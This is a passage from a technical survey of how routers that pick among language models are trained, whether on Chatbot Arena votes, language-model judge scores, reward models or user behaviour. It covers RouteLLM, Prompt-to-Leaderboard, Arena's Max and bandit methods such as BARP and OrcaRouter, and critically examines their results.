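| BERT | 0.391 | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.573 | 29% | 78% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.580 | 25% | 74% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.610 | 38% | 59% |

Three of the four designs did better than random routing. Matrix factorization needed only half as many GPT-4 calls as the random router to recover half the gap. But it needed almost as many to recover 80% of the gap, and at that level only similarity-weighted ranking still saved many calls. The other two successful routers seem to have found some prompts on which GPT-4 clearly helped and sorted the rest little better than chance.

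The gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 was also small. GPT-4 scored 9.3 out of 10 and a router that recovered half the gap scored 8.8, which implies that Mixtral alone scored about 8.3. Ong and colleagues point out that 8.8 is 95% of GPT-4's score, but Mixtral alone already reached about 89%.

BERT did clearly worse than chance. Ong and colleagues say that BERT and Llama both performed close to random, and they blame this on too little data for models with so many parameters. Their figures don't fit that explanation well, since Llama is by far the largest of the four routers and did almost as well as matrix factorization. Their statement elsewhere that routers trained on the same data can differ widely "without a clear explanation" seems closer to the truth.

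This test is also indirect for a router trained on votes. A language model graded the answers on MT Bench, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred the routers' answers. They do show that a router can learn something from human votes about how a language model will grade answers. Adding labels from such a judge improved all four designs.

### A separate leaderboard for every prompt

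*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* appeared in March 2025 and used up to 1.5 million votes, about twenty times as many as RouteLLM. Its method needs no tiers. The team took an ordinary chat model and removed its last layer, which predicts the next word. They replaced it with a layer that outputs one number for each of 130 models, and trained the network until the numbers made the recorded votes as likely as possible. The numbers are Bradley–Terry scores that apply only to the prompt at hand:

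$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid z) = \sigma\bigl(\theta_i(z) - \theta_j(z)\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the prompt, $\theta_i(z)$ is the score of model $i$ on that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before. One model may score highest on a request for a poem and another on a request for a proof.

Calculating a separate ranking for each topic instead would take far more votes. The team estimates that a stable ranking for SQL, a language for querying databases, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern SQL, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total. A single prompt would never get enough votes for its own ranking, so the network learns from votes on related prompts.

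It can also learn from visitors who dislike both answers. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a win over a terrible answer looks the same as a win over a good one. The team therefore added an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed score of zero. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ on this new scale, the chance that a visitor votes "both are bad" is

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

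Two models with scores of 0 get this verdict a third of the time, while two models with scores of 2 get it about 6% of the time. The scores therefore contain some information about whether an answer is good enough, as well as which of two answers is better. This partly addresses the objection that votes only compare answers.

The team tested the predictions on 41,507 votes that the network had not seen. Arena's overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than a constant guess, and the best version of the new method improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. Which model wins therefore depends a great deal on the prompt.

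A company can use the same network to rank models for its own work without collecting any votes. It feeds in a sample of its users' prompts, and the software combines the predictions into one ranking. In tests on Chinese prompts and on maths prompts, a sample of 100 to 250 was enough to come close to the best ranking the team could expect. The team calls this personalization, but it adapts only to what people ask. Two users who type the same prompt get the same model, even if one likes brief answers and the other likes detailed ones.

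### Winning as often as possible within a budget

The network's scores still have to be turned into a choice. With no limit on cost, the router picks the model with the highest score on the prompt. With a limit, it may have to choose at random between several models, and *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* finds the best odds by solving this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i \sum_j q_j\, P(i \text{ beats } j \mid z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i c_i \le C, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1, \quad \pi_i \ge 0$$

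The router sends the prompt to model $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, at an average cost of $c_i$. The budget is $C$, and $q_j$ is the share of comparisons in which the opponent is model $j$. Problems of this form are linear programs, which standard software solves quickly. The team calculates each model's cost from its price per token and its average answer length on Arena, so favouring prompts with short answers doesn't lower the router's calculated cost, as it would if cost were based on the actual tokens.

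As written, the program applies the budget to each prompt separately, which can waste money. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per prompt, an expensive one costs 10, the budget is 4, and the opponent is always the cheap model. The expensive model beats it 90% of the time on a third of the prompts and 55% on the rest. The program sends a third of each kind of prompt to the expensive model and wins about 56% of comparisons. For the same money, an operator could send the expensive model all the prompts of the first kind and none of the second, and win about 63%. The price-penalty rule can do this because it uses a single lambda for all prompts.

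The best such router could be defined as the one with the highest win rate against a given mix of opponents, or as the one that would rank highest on the leaderboard if Arena treated the router as a single model. The paper proves that both definitions lead to the same choice under the Bradley–Terry model.

The proof is short. Call the router's average win rate $R$. The leaderboard gives the router the score $\theta'$ at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts exactly that win rate:

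$$\sum_j q_j\, \sigma(\theta' - \theta_j) = R$$

The left side increases with $\theta'$, so a higher win rate always means a higher score. Solving the equation for $\theta'$ also gives an estimate of the router's rank before anyone has voted on it.

This works only if a single score per model can explain the votes on a prompt, which is not always possible. For example, three equally large groups of visitors might rank three models' answers differently, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each visitor's preferences are consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of the votes. Circular preferences like these are called intransitive. If the visitors compare each pair equally often, the three models get equal scores, and the formula predicts a tie every time.

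The theorem fails when preferences are intransitive, as the team acknowledges. Under Bradley–Terry, the same language model is the best choice against every opponent, but in this example A is the best choice against B and the worst against C. The program calculates win rates from the scores, so it would have no basis for choosing A against B, even though A would win two thirds of the votes. It is hard to know how common such cycles are because Arena rarely collects many votes on the same prompt.

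### The live test of January 2025

The team then tested the method on real visitors by entering four routers of different sizes in Chatbot Arena from 19 to 27 January 2025, each as if it were a single model. Visitors cast 8,616 votes comparing the routers with public models. The routers had no cost limit and chose among 34 models. They mostly sent maths to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to Google's Gemini-exp-1206.

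The best router scored 1389, while Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model in the pool, scored 1364. Arena's scale follows chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 25-point lead means the router should win about 54% of votes in a direct contest. When the team judged every system by its worst category of prompt, the lead grew to 51 points, or about 57% of votes. The router had most to gain where a single model was weak, because it could send those prompts to other models.

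The 25-point figure probably overstates the benefit somewhat. It comes from the highest-scoring of four routers, which was the second smallest even though larger routers generally did better. The team says that statistical variation can explain its unusually high score. All four routers beat Gemini-exp-1206 on new prompts with new voters, which is more convincing and shows that a router trained on votes can clearly win more votes than any model in its pool.

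### Arena's Max

By early February 2026, Arena had turned this idea into a product called Max. In its announcement, Arena says more than 5 million votes power the router, but gives few details of how it works. Max probably descends from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. Evan Frick worked on both, and Arena entered Max on the leaderboard under the codename "theta-hat", the name of the paper's symbol for its estimated scores.

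The basic version came first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500 and led the major categories, including coding and maths. The field of opponents had changed since January 2025, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1389. A second version, which also takes speed into account, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. On Arena's scale, a five-point difference corresponds to a vote split of about 51% to 49%. Waiting time plays the same role here as price in the earlier decision rules.

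Arena's *March 2026* (2026) argues that routers are useful even when the leading models are all good at nearly everything, because those models differ in ways too fine for an overall leaderboard to show.

According to an Arena help page (2026), Max handled only text when it came out. By May 2026, Arena had extended it to web search, image understanding, image generation, image editing and web page design, and had made it the default for direct chat. Arena reports that Max outranked every model in its pool in each of these areas except image editing, where it came second for both single-image and multi-image edits. These comparisons cover only the models available when Arena last trained and evaluated Max.

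The improvement in votes was sometimes tiny. On prompts with images to interpret, Max sent 62% of traffic to one OpenAI model and scored 3 points above the best single model, a difference of less than half a percentage point of the vote. Max was also more than 20 seconds faster than that model, so speed was the main benefit. For edits to several images, Arena gave speed more weight, and Max was 22 seconds faster than the top model but ranked below it.

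Arena also offers routing to software developers through a research preview. Arena's *Routing Modes* describes an automatic mode that uses live rankings built on votes to balance quality, speed and cost. By default, it picks a model for the first prompt and keeps it for the rest of the session. If a conversation opens with a greeting and moves on to a difficult proof, the model chosen for the greeting also handles the proof, unless the developer changes the setting. Arena's *Limitations* notes that this mode runs on an early version of Max and that developers shouldn't expect it to do equally well on all tasks.

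### Whether winning votes means being the most capable

Arena says in its announcement that Max sends each prompt to the "most capable model" for it, but Arena infers that capability from votes. The most capable model may often win votes, especially when visitors can tell whether an answer works. A more exact claim would be that Max picks the model most likely to please Arena's visitors, after allowing for speed.

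The leaderboard result isn't decisive, because Arena used the same kind of vote to train Max and to rank it. A router could learn any quirk in visitors' taste from old votes and score well because new votes share it. Arena also collects the votes, runs the leaderboard and now enters its own router. That is a good reason to want a test from someone else, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

Supporters could fairly reply that routers are normally tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Researchers who train routers on answer keys also test them on answer keys, and nobody considers that circular as long as the questions are new. Arena's test used new votes from people who didn't know they were judging a router. If the aim is to give people answers they prefer, this is the right test, and Max did very well on it. This argument supports using votes as a target, but it doesn't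 justify the word "capable".

Supporters can also point to Max's results on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that don't depend on visitors' votes. Arena reports that Max performed on par with the top models, even though it hadn't explicitly optimized Max for these tests. A news item on longform.social lists Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) among the benchmarks.

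This is useful evidence that Max doesn't win votes by sending people to charming but incompetent models. It is weaker evidence that Max finds the most capable model for each prompt. A router that picked at random among several top models would score about as well as they do, while one that could tell which of them would answer each question correctly should beat them all. Max came out ahead on votes, but Arena claims only that it kept up on the benchmarks. Most of what Arena's visitors ask may be too different from exam questions for their votes to help much.

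The argument about serving the user also has a gap. The voters are visitors to Arena, a free website that compares chatbots, and a company's customers may want something else. A visitor trying out chatbots might enjoy a long, lively answer that would annoy a nurse checking a dose during a shift. A company that serves nurses can give *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* their prompts and get a ranking for that kind of question, but the ranking will still predict how Arena's visitors would vote. To find out what the nurses prefer, the company would have to ask them or observe what they do.

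## The case for judge and reward-model scores

A company that serves nurses can get labels for its router without surveying them. It can write down what nurses need, for example that an answer should give the dose first and stay under 50 words, and have a language model judge grade answers against those criteria. If a hospital changes its policy, the company can edit the criteria and have the judge grade the same answers again. Votes don't give the company this control, because they record which answer a visitor liked but not why.

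A judge can also compare any two models on any prompt, including prompts that have never appeared on Chatbot Arena. RouteLLM had about 32 votes per pair of models on average, and a new service has no votes from its own users. For a task with no answer key and no users, a judge may be the only affordable source of labels.

Supporters of this target can accept that the judge is sometimes wrong, because a router learns from thousands of prompts and the judge's random mistakes largely cancel out. Most of the dispute about judges is over systematic mistakes, which don't cancel.

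### From text similarity to GPT-4 as a judge

Early routers of this kind used a cruder grader. In *Hybrid LLM* (2024), Ding and colleagues scored answers with BARTScore, which uses a small language model to estimate how well an answer matches a reference text. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on about 20% of prompts, so a router could improve scores by sending those prompts to Llama 2. Ding and colleagues claim up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* lists figures for each pair of models, which show that the claim held when both models were Llama 2 models of different sizes. With Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the same saving lowered the BARTScore by 2.9%. Similarity to a reference is also a poor measure of quality for open-ended requests, since a good bedtime story may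 be very different from the one in the dataset.

*Routing to the Expert* (2023) replaced the reference text with a reward model. Its router, Zooter, learned from the reward model's scores for answers by every model in the pool, so the training set needed prompts but no human labels. The scores were noisy, so the team smoothed them using topic tags on the prompts. Lu and colleagues (2024) report that, across 26 test sets, Zooter did better on average than the best single model and came first on 44% of tasks. It also beat several systems that had every model answer and then let a reward model pick the winner. Those systems had the advantage of reading the answers before choosing, so they probably lost partly because a reward model's score for a single answer was unreliable.

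Ong and colleagues then used GPT-4 as a judge for RouteLLM. They collected about 120,000 comparisons for roughly $700, or 0.6 cents each. The price was low partly because the prompts and GPT-4's answers came from an existing dataset, so they paid only for GPT-4's verdicts and for answers from Mixtral, the cheap model.

### What the judged labels added to RouteLLM

Ong and colleagues added these comparisons to the human votes and retrained all four of their routers. The table gives the average share of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 that each router recovered on MT Bench, where random routing scores about 0.5.

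| Router | Gap recovered, votes only | Gap recovered, votes and judge | GPT-4 calls needed to recover 80%, votes only | GPT-4 calls needed to recover 80%, votes and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.391 | 0.751 | 88% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.573 | 0.679 | 78% | 49% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.580 | 0.802 | 74% | 31% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.610 | 0.759 | 59% | 36% |

These are large improvements. Matrix factorization needed less than half as many GPT-4 calls as before to recover 80% of the gap, and BERT went from clearly worse than chance to almost matching similarity-weighted ranking.

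The table doesn't compare human votes and judge scores fairly, though. The judged set was almost twice as large as the set of votes, and all of it compared GPT-4 with Mixtral, the pair being tested, while the votes covered 64 models. The same number of human votes on that pair might have helped just as much. Supporters of judges would answer that no one could have collected 120,000 such votes for $700.

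A more serious objection is that GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the two candidates, and that a language model also grades MT Bench. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style of writing, the router could learn that bias and the MT Bench grader could then reward it. Ong and colleagues state in a footnote that they followed published recommendations for removing bias from GPT-4's judgements.

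Two of their other results are more reassuring than the footnote. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, so a grader's preferences can't affect the score. All four routers did worse than random on it when trained on votes alone (0.44 to 0.48) and better than random with the judged labels (0.53 to 0.62). Ong and colleagues also had the routers trained on GPT-4 and Mixtral choose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and between two sizes of Llama 3.1, without further training. The routers recovered between 0.66 and 0.77 of the gap on MT Bench. Neither pair includes GPT-4, so its preference for its own answers can't explain the success, but a preference for long answers could if the judge and the grader shared it.

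Where an answer key exists, labels from it seem to improve a router more per example than a judge's labels do. About 1,500 exam questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, raised the matrix factorization router from 0.524 to 0.597 on MMLU. The 120,000 judged comparisons raised it from 0.475 to 0.565 on GSM8K. These results somewhat overstate the answer key's advantage, because the 1,500 questions came from the same exam as the test.

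### How a biased judge moves traffic

The usual suspicions about language model judges are that they favour longer answers, the answer they read first, and answers from their own model family. The damage to a router depends on whether the bias is the same on every prompt. The judge's score for model $m$ on prompt $x$ can be split into four parts:

$$s_m(x) = q_m(x) + a(x) + b_m + e_m(x)$$

The first part, $q_m(x)$, is the quality the operator cares about. The second, $a(x)$, is the judge's leniency on that prompt, which doesn't change how the models compare because every model gets it. The third, $b_m$, is a fixed bonus for one model, and the fourth, $e_m(x)$, is a bonus for that model that changes with the prompt.

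Suppose a router chooses between a small and a large model, and the large one must lead by more than 1 point to justify its price. A third of the prompts are maths, a third ask for advice and a third are greetings. These invented figures show the large model's lead:

| Prompt | True lead | With a fixed bonus of 0.6 | With a length bonus on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Advice | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
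| Greetings | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An unbiased judge would have the router send only maths to the large model. With the fixed bonus, the router also sends it the advice prompts, and with a fixed bonus of 1 it would send it everything. When there are only two models, the operator can easily undo this bias by raising the required lead by the size of the bonus. An operator who sends the large model as many prompts as the budget allows doesn't need to know the bonus, because a fixed bonus doesn't change the order of the prompts. In a larger pool, each model may have its own bonus, and the operator would have to estimate each one by checking a sample of the judge's scores against human ratings or an answer key.

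The length bonus affects only the advice prompts, on which the large model writes more. It shifts less traffic to the large model than a large fixed bonus would, but it is harder to correct because the large model's lead is now bigger on advice than on maths. If the operator notices the rising bill and raises the required lead to 2.1, the router sends advice to the large model and maths to the small one.

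By the same reasoning, RouteLLM's 0.802 could be inflated only if its training labels and its grades shared a bias that varies with the prompt. The test fixes the share of prompts that go to GPT-4, so a constant bias by GPT-4 toward its own answers in the training labels would hardly change which prompts those are. A constant bonus for GPT-4 in the grading would pull every router's result toward that of a random router, making good routers look worse.

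A judge's bias toward the first answer works as a fixed bonus for the large model if developers always put that model's answer first, and mostly adds noise if they shuffle the order. Developers can largely remove the bias by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of verdicts they pay for, and the extra ties may favour the cheap model, as tied votes can.

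Length bias is harder to correct. A statistician can estimate how much each extra word raises the score and subtract it, but some prompts need long answers, and the correction would then unfairly lower the score of the model that gave them. The obvious remedy for family bias is a judge from a company with no model in the pool, but such a judge gets harder to find as the pool grows. Neither remedy would have helped Garg and Sagtani's judge with the confident wrong answers to medical questions, for which it needed the answer key. Zooter's smoothing can remove random errors, but a bias that affects a whole topic would probably remain.

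### Predicting a score before there is an answer

A reward model grades finished answers, while a router has to choose before any exist. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, asked whether the prompt alone is enough to predict the average score a model would earn:

$$\text{ER}_m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim m(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

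Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average is over all answers model $m$ might give to that prompt.

One study used 4,000 prompts, split equally among chat, instruction following, maths and programming. Five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters each generated 32 answers to every prompt, and three small reward models scored each answer. This produced 640,000 answers and nearly two million scores, far more than most teams could afford to collect from human raters. Sampling each model repeatedly also avoids the misleading labels that a single run can give.

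The predictor is very simple. An off-the-shelf program turns the prompt into 1,024 numbers, and a linear formula for each language model converts these into an expected score. Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted the formulas on half the prompts and tested them on the rest. For one reward model, OpenAssistant, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in average scores, depending on the language model. For the other two, GRM-2B and InternLM, the range was 22% to 45%. Within a single category, the predictions were often much weaker. For Llama 3.1 8B's maths answers as scored by GRM-2B, they were worse than always guessing the average score.

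Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which fixes only the difference between the two scores. The reward model could add 5 points to every answer to a question about poetry without changing which answer it prefers. This offset is the leniency term $a(x)$ from above. It cancels when a router compares two models, but it could have made the scores unpredictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that the scores end up on a common scale because the training data contain many prompts with only a few answers each, but they call this speculation.

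The router applies the usual price penalty, with the number of parameters standing in for price. It did better than any fixed model or random routing. For two of the reward models, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's true category and used the model with the best average score in that category, after allowing for cost. For GRM-2B, the rule got slightly higher scores at one point, at a higher cost, partly because a single model scored highest on most of the prompts in some categories.

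Zooter did about as well as the new router on these prompts, but the new router is easier to extend. Adding a model requires fitting one more formula to that model's answers, whereas a router trained on pairwise comparisons would need comparisons between the new model and each of the old ones.

An average can mislead if a model usually answers badly and occasionally brilliantly. Hasanaliyev and colleagues give a guarantee for the case where scores stay fairly close to their average. If model 1 leads model 0 by $\Delta$ in expected score, then

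$$P(\text{model 1 scores higher}) \ge 1 - e^{-\Delta^2 / 4\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ bounds how widely the scores for a prompt spread. A lead of $2\sigma$ guarantees that model 1 wins at least 63% of the time. A lead of $\sigma$ guarantees only 22%, which is no use to a router, although the true figure may be far higher.

The larger weakness is that the same reward model supplied the training labels and the test scores. The experiment shows that a router can find answers a reward model will score highly, but not whether people would like them too. When Hasanaliyev and colleagues used correctness on 12,000 multiple-choice questions as the reward, the router again came close to the category rule and beat Zooter. This is good evidence for the prediction method, but it doesn't test whether the reward models' scores are any good.

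### When the reward has several parts

Some newer routers learn by reinforcement learning. The router tries out choices, receives a reward for each, and training makes the rewarded choices more likely. The reward is usually a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_m \lambda_m\, r^{(m)}$$

in which a judge's score might sit next to correctness, speed and correct formatting. (The $\lambda_m$ here are the weights of the parts.) Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, studied what can go wrong with such sums. Their router is a small language model that reasons about a question, may consult any of six other models, and writes the final answer. Its main reward is word overlap with a known answer, but the problems they describe would affect a judge's score in the same way.

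The simplest problem is that the parts of a reward can have different scales. If correctness is scored from 0 to 1 and speed from 0 to 10, speed can change the total ten times as much as correctness can, even with equal weights. A correct answer with a speed score of 4 then earns 5 points, and a wrong answer with a speed score of 6 earns 6, so training favours the wrong answer.

Many current methods have the router make several attempts at the same prompt, subtract the average reward and divide by the spread. ReCal does this for each part before adding them up:

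$$A_j = \sum_m \lambda_m\, \frac{r_j^{(m)} - \mu^{(m)}}{\sigma^{(m)}}$$

Here $A_j$ measures how strongly training should encourage attempt $j$, and $\mu^{(m)}$ and $\sigma^{(m)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of part $m$ over the attempts. In the example, the correct answer now gets +1 for correctness and −1 for speed, and the wrong one gets the reverse. If the designer gives correctness twice the weight of speed, the correct answer gets the higher $A_j$.

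ReCal also gives an attempt no credit for speed or format unless its answer is good enough. Dividing by the spread can turn a trivial difference between attempts into a large one. ReCal partly offsets this by giving more weight to prompts whose attempts earned very different rewards. It also rescales each dataset so that none dominates training.

On seven sets of factual questions, ReCal exactly matched the known answer 48.1% of the time on average, against 41.4% for Router-R1, an earlier router trained by reinforcement learning. The gain is 6.7 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms, though Yu and colleagues call it a relative gain of 6.7%. Accuracy fell to 43.0% without the separate treatment of each part, and to 45.6% without the rebalancing across prompts and datasets.

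ReCal trains its router to optimize more than correct answers. Its reward includes a bonus, unrelated to answer quality, for choosing models the router has rarely used, which guards against routing collapse. When Yu and colleagues removed the bonus, training became unstable and the reward dropped.

### Criteria that a model learns to write

*Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the use of explicit criteria furthest. Its router, RoRo, works inside a single answer. A small model drafts each step of a solution, and the router either accepts the step or has a larger model rewrite it. A wrong final answer doesn't reveal which of 30 such decisions was bad, and no answer key exists for them.

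Ye and colleagues therefore wrote three criteria: the router should call the large model near the first serious mistake, the large model's rewrite should repair the reasoning, and easy steps should stay with the small model. One language model then learned to write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) for each problem, and a second learned to score solutions against it. Both trained on ranked pairs of solutions. A correct solution ranked above an incorrect one, and if both were correct, the cheaper one ranked higher. When results and costs were similar, the ranking was based on the three original criteria.

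The reward for a complete solution combines correctness, cost and the rubric score:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} - 0.001\,C + 0.5\,R_{\text{process}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of tokens the large model wrote. Taken literally, the formula lets 1,000 tokens cancel out the reward for a correct answer, yet the trained router used 5,777 on one competition problem that it solved. With the parts of the reward scaled this way, a router would have learned to avoid the large model almost entirely, so Ye and colleagues probably rescaled the token count.

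They also built a filter to remove bad criteria, which they tested on about 1,200 recorded solutions. A criterion passes only if it still predicts the preferred solution after accounting for correctness and cost, gives different solutions different scores, and does more than reveal whether the final answer was right. Without the filter, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.8 points on OmniMath, two sets of maths problems. Without any rubric score, it fell by 2.2 and 3.4 points. At 20% of the large model's computing cost, RoRo averaged 61.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 59.3% for TRIM, a similar router trained only on outcomes and cost.

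These gains are modest, but they are stronger evidence than a high score from another judge would be, because all five benchmarks have known answers. However, the filter can't detect a mistake in the three original criteria, because some of the preferences it checks against came from them. In maths, such a mistake would eventually show up as wrong answers, but if a company used the same method for advice or stories, nothing outside the judge would reveal it.

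### Testing routers on people

People can provide an outside check by voting on the routers' choices. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a website that collects such votes and, despite its name, uses no language model as a judge. A user types a prompt and sets a budget, and 19 routers each pick a model that the budget allows. The site shows answers from the two models that received the most picks, and the user votes as on Chatbot Arena. Every router that picked the winning model gets a win, and routers that picked neither model get no result.

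By 8 June 2026 the site had only 109 votes. RouteLLM's matrix factorization ranked first, with a win rate of 67%, while its similarity-weighted ranking came 16th with 27%. Hybrid LLM's method came 18th with 18%, which would fit two wins in eleven comparisons. Lai, Hu and Ye warn against treating the ranking as definitive. The results also can't show whether judged labels are better or worse than votes, because the site's shared toolbox can train these methods on new data, and the labels may differ from those the methods' inventors used.

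The way the site picks its two models creates another problem. If only one router picks the model that would give the best answer, users never see that answer, and the router gets no credit for its choice.

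## The case for learning from what users do

People leave evidence of what they want whenever they use a chatbot, whereas a voting website has to ask for their opinions. A user who dislikes an answer may rephrase the question, give a thumbs-down or switch to another model, while a satisfied user may copy the answer and leave.

The best argument for training a router on such behaviour is that it comes from the people the router serves and concerns the prompts they actually type. Nurses abbreviate drug names and ask follow-up questions in the middle of a shift, which exams don't reproduce. Behaviour can also reflect what happened after the answer. If a program crashes, the programmer often comes back with the error message, which gives the operator evidence of a fault that an Arena visitor or a language model judge might have missed when reading the code.

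Prompts and models also keep changing. OpenAI added credit scores and virtual fitting of clothes to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, and both will have brought in new kinds of question. It also retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after launching it, so a table of GPT-5's results on thousands of prompts would have been useless there by the spring. Someone has to pay for a new table each time, whereas users keep supplying behaviour to learn from as long as they use the service. An operator could also get fresh labels by paying for a judge to grade live answers every day, but behaviour is the only source that users supply in the course of their own work.

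The operator can choose signals that depend on more than a good first impression. In August 2026, OpenAI changed how it recommends plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software, so that it favours those people keep using after installation. A router could also learn from whether people stay with the model it picked.

### One outcome per prompt

A live router normally sends each prompt to only one model, so there is no record of how well the others would have done. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and a gambler facing a row of them learns only about the one he plays. The context is the information available before the choice, which for a router is the prompt.

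A router that always follows past averages can get stuck. Suppose the small model has succeeded on 70 of 99 prompts and the large one on 2 of 3. The averages are 71% and 67%, so the router picks the small model from then on. Three prompts are too few to judge the large model, but the router will never send it any more.

The usual remedy is to give little-tried models a bonus. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a commercial router that does this with LinUCB, a method from 2010. It turns each prompt into 424 numbers and scores model $a$ by

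$$s_a(x) = x^{\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for the prompt and $\hat\theta_a$ holds the weights learned for the model, so the first term is the predicted reward. The matrix $A_a$ records the prompts the model has answered. The second term is the bonus, which is large when the model has answered few similar prompts, and $\alpha$ sets how much the router explores.

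In a simple version that doesn't use the prompt, the predicted reward is the number of successes divided by one more than the number of tries, and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{\text{tries}+1}$. The small model in the example then scores 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 and the large one 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so the router tries the large model again. If the large model fails on its next two prompts, its score falls to 0.74 and the router returns to the small one.

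When a router explores, some users get answers from a model that it predicted would do worse. This hardly matters for a bedtime story, but it is hard to defend when a nurse is checking a dose. An operator can forbid exploration on risky prompts, but the router then learns nothing new about which model handles them best.

### Turning behaviour into a reward

A bandit method needs one number after each answer. With Bao and colleagues' default weights, the reward is

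$$r = g - 0.4\,\tilde c - 0.3\,\tilde\ell - p$$

where $g$ is a quality score from 0 to 1, $\tilde c$ and $\tilde\ell$ are cost and waiting time as shares of a maximum, and $p$ is a penalty for failures such as a malformed answer. The operator decides where $g$ comes from. Bao and colleagues mention automatic checks, a language model judge and user feedback.

The weight on waiting can matter a great deal for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If the maximum wait is two minutes, a reasoning model that takes the full two minutes loses 0.30, and a fast model that takes six seconds loses 0.015. Even if both cost the same, the reasoning model's quality score has to be more than 0.285 higher for it to be worth choosing. When $g$ is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, the reasoning model has to satisfy more than an extra 28.5% of users.

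User feedback is also incomplete. Most people never rate an answer, so the operator has to decide how to treat missing ratings. If a missing rating counts as a failure, the router will favour models whose answers provoke a reaction. If the operator drops unrated answers, the router learns only from people who bother to rate, many of whom may be unusually annoyed or unusually pleased.

### Tests with simulated users

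Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a router called BARP using only the chosen model's result for each query. BARP is a small neural network that gives each model a probability and, during training, picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its reward is a weighted difference of quality and cost. The reward weights are part of the input, so an operator can change them without retraining.

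After each choice, BARP adjusts its probabilities to reduce

$$L = -(r-b)\log \pi(a) - \beta H(\pi)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward in the current batch of prompts, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability BARP had given to the model it picked. A choice that earned more than the average becomes more likely, and one that earned less becomes less likely. The term $H(\pi)$ is larger when the probabilities are more even, which discourages BARP from settling on one model too early.

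Over eight sets of questions, BARP scored 70.8% and cost $0.47 per 1,000 prompts. Always using GPT-4, the largest model in the pool, scored 68.5% and cost $3.29. BARP's lead came entirely from two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On the other six, BARP averaged 79.5% and GPT-4 averaged 79.6%. Nearly matching GPT-4 at a much lower price would still be an excellent result.

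BARP also beat GraphRouter, an earlier router that trains on every model's results and scored 60.6%. Wei and colleagues credit this to training BARP under the same restriction as a live router. That seems unlikely, because discarding information shouldn't help by itself. They also report no version of BARP trained on full results. GraphRouter may have been poorly suited to the test. On one set it scored 46.8%, below the 52.4% that the smallest model in the pool scored on its own.

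Wei and colleagues used a simulation rather than live users. They had stored results for every model and hid the ones BARP hadn't chosen, and they acknowledge that this differs from learning online. The simulation also gave BARP more information than a live service would. BARP went through the training prompts 100 times, making a fresh random choice each time, so it could get several models' results on the same prompt. A live router usually gets a prompt once.

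Bao and colleagues simulated feedback in a similar way, using 5,000 stored prompts and ten models. Their scores are on RouterArena's scale from 0 to 100, which combines accuracy with the logarithm of cost:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat | 70.3 |
| Standard LinUCB, one outcome per prompt | 69.8 |
| Best of four bandit methods, one outcome per prompt | 70.7 |
| OrcaRouter as submitted to RouterArena | 72.1 |
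| Perfect choice for every prompt | 80.7 |

Learning from one outcome per prompt was barely better than always using the same cheap model. The reason may be that each model has too little data. If the router sees each of 5,000 prompts once, each of ten models gets about 500 results, from which LinUCB has to estimate 424 weights. If every model were run on every prompt, each would have 5,000 results.

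The submitted OrcaRouter was trained first on full results for a separate set of prompts, then on single outcomes for the 5,000. Bao and colleagues tested it with learning switched off. They give no score for the version trained on full results alone, so we can't tell whether the single outcomes added anything. OrcaRouter's 1.3-point lead over the best bandit method may come from the extra training prompts.

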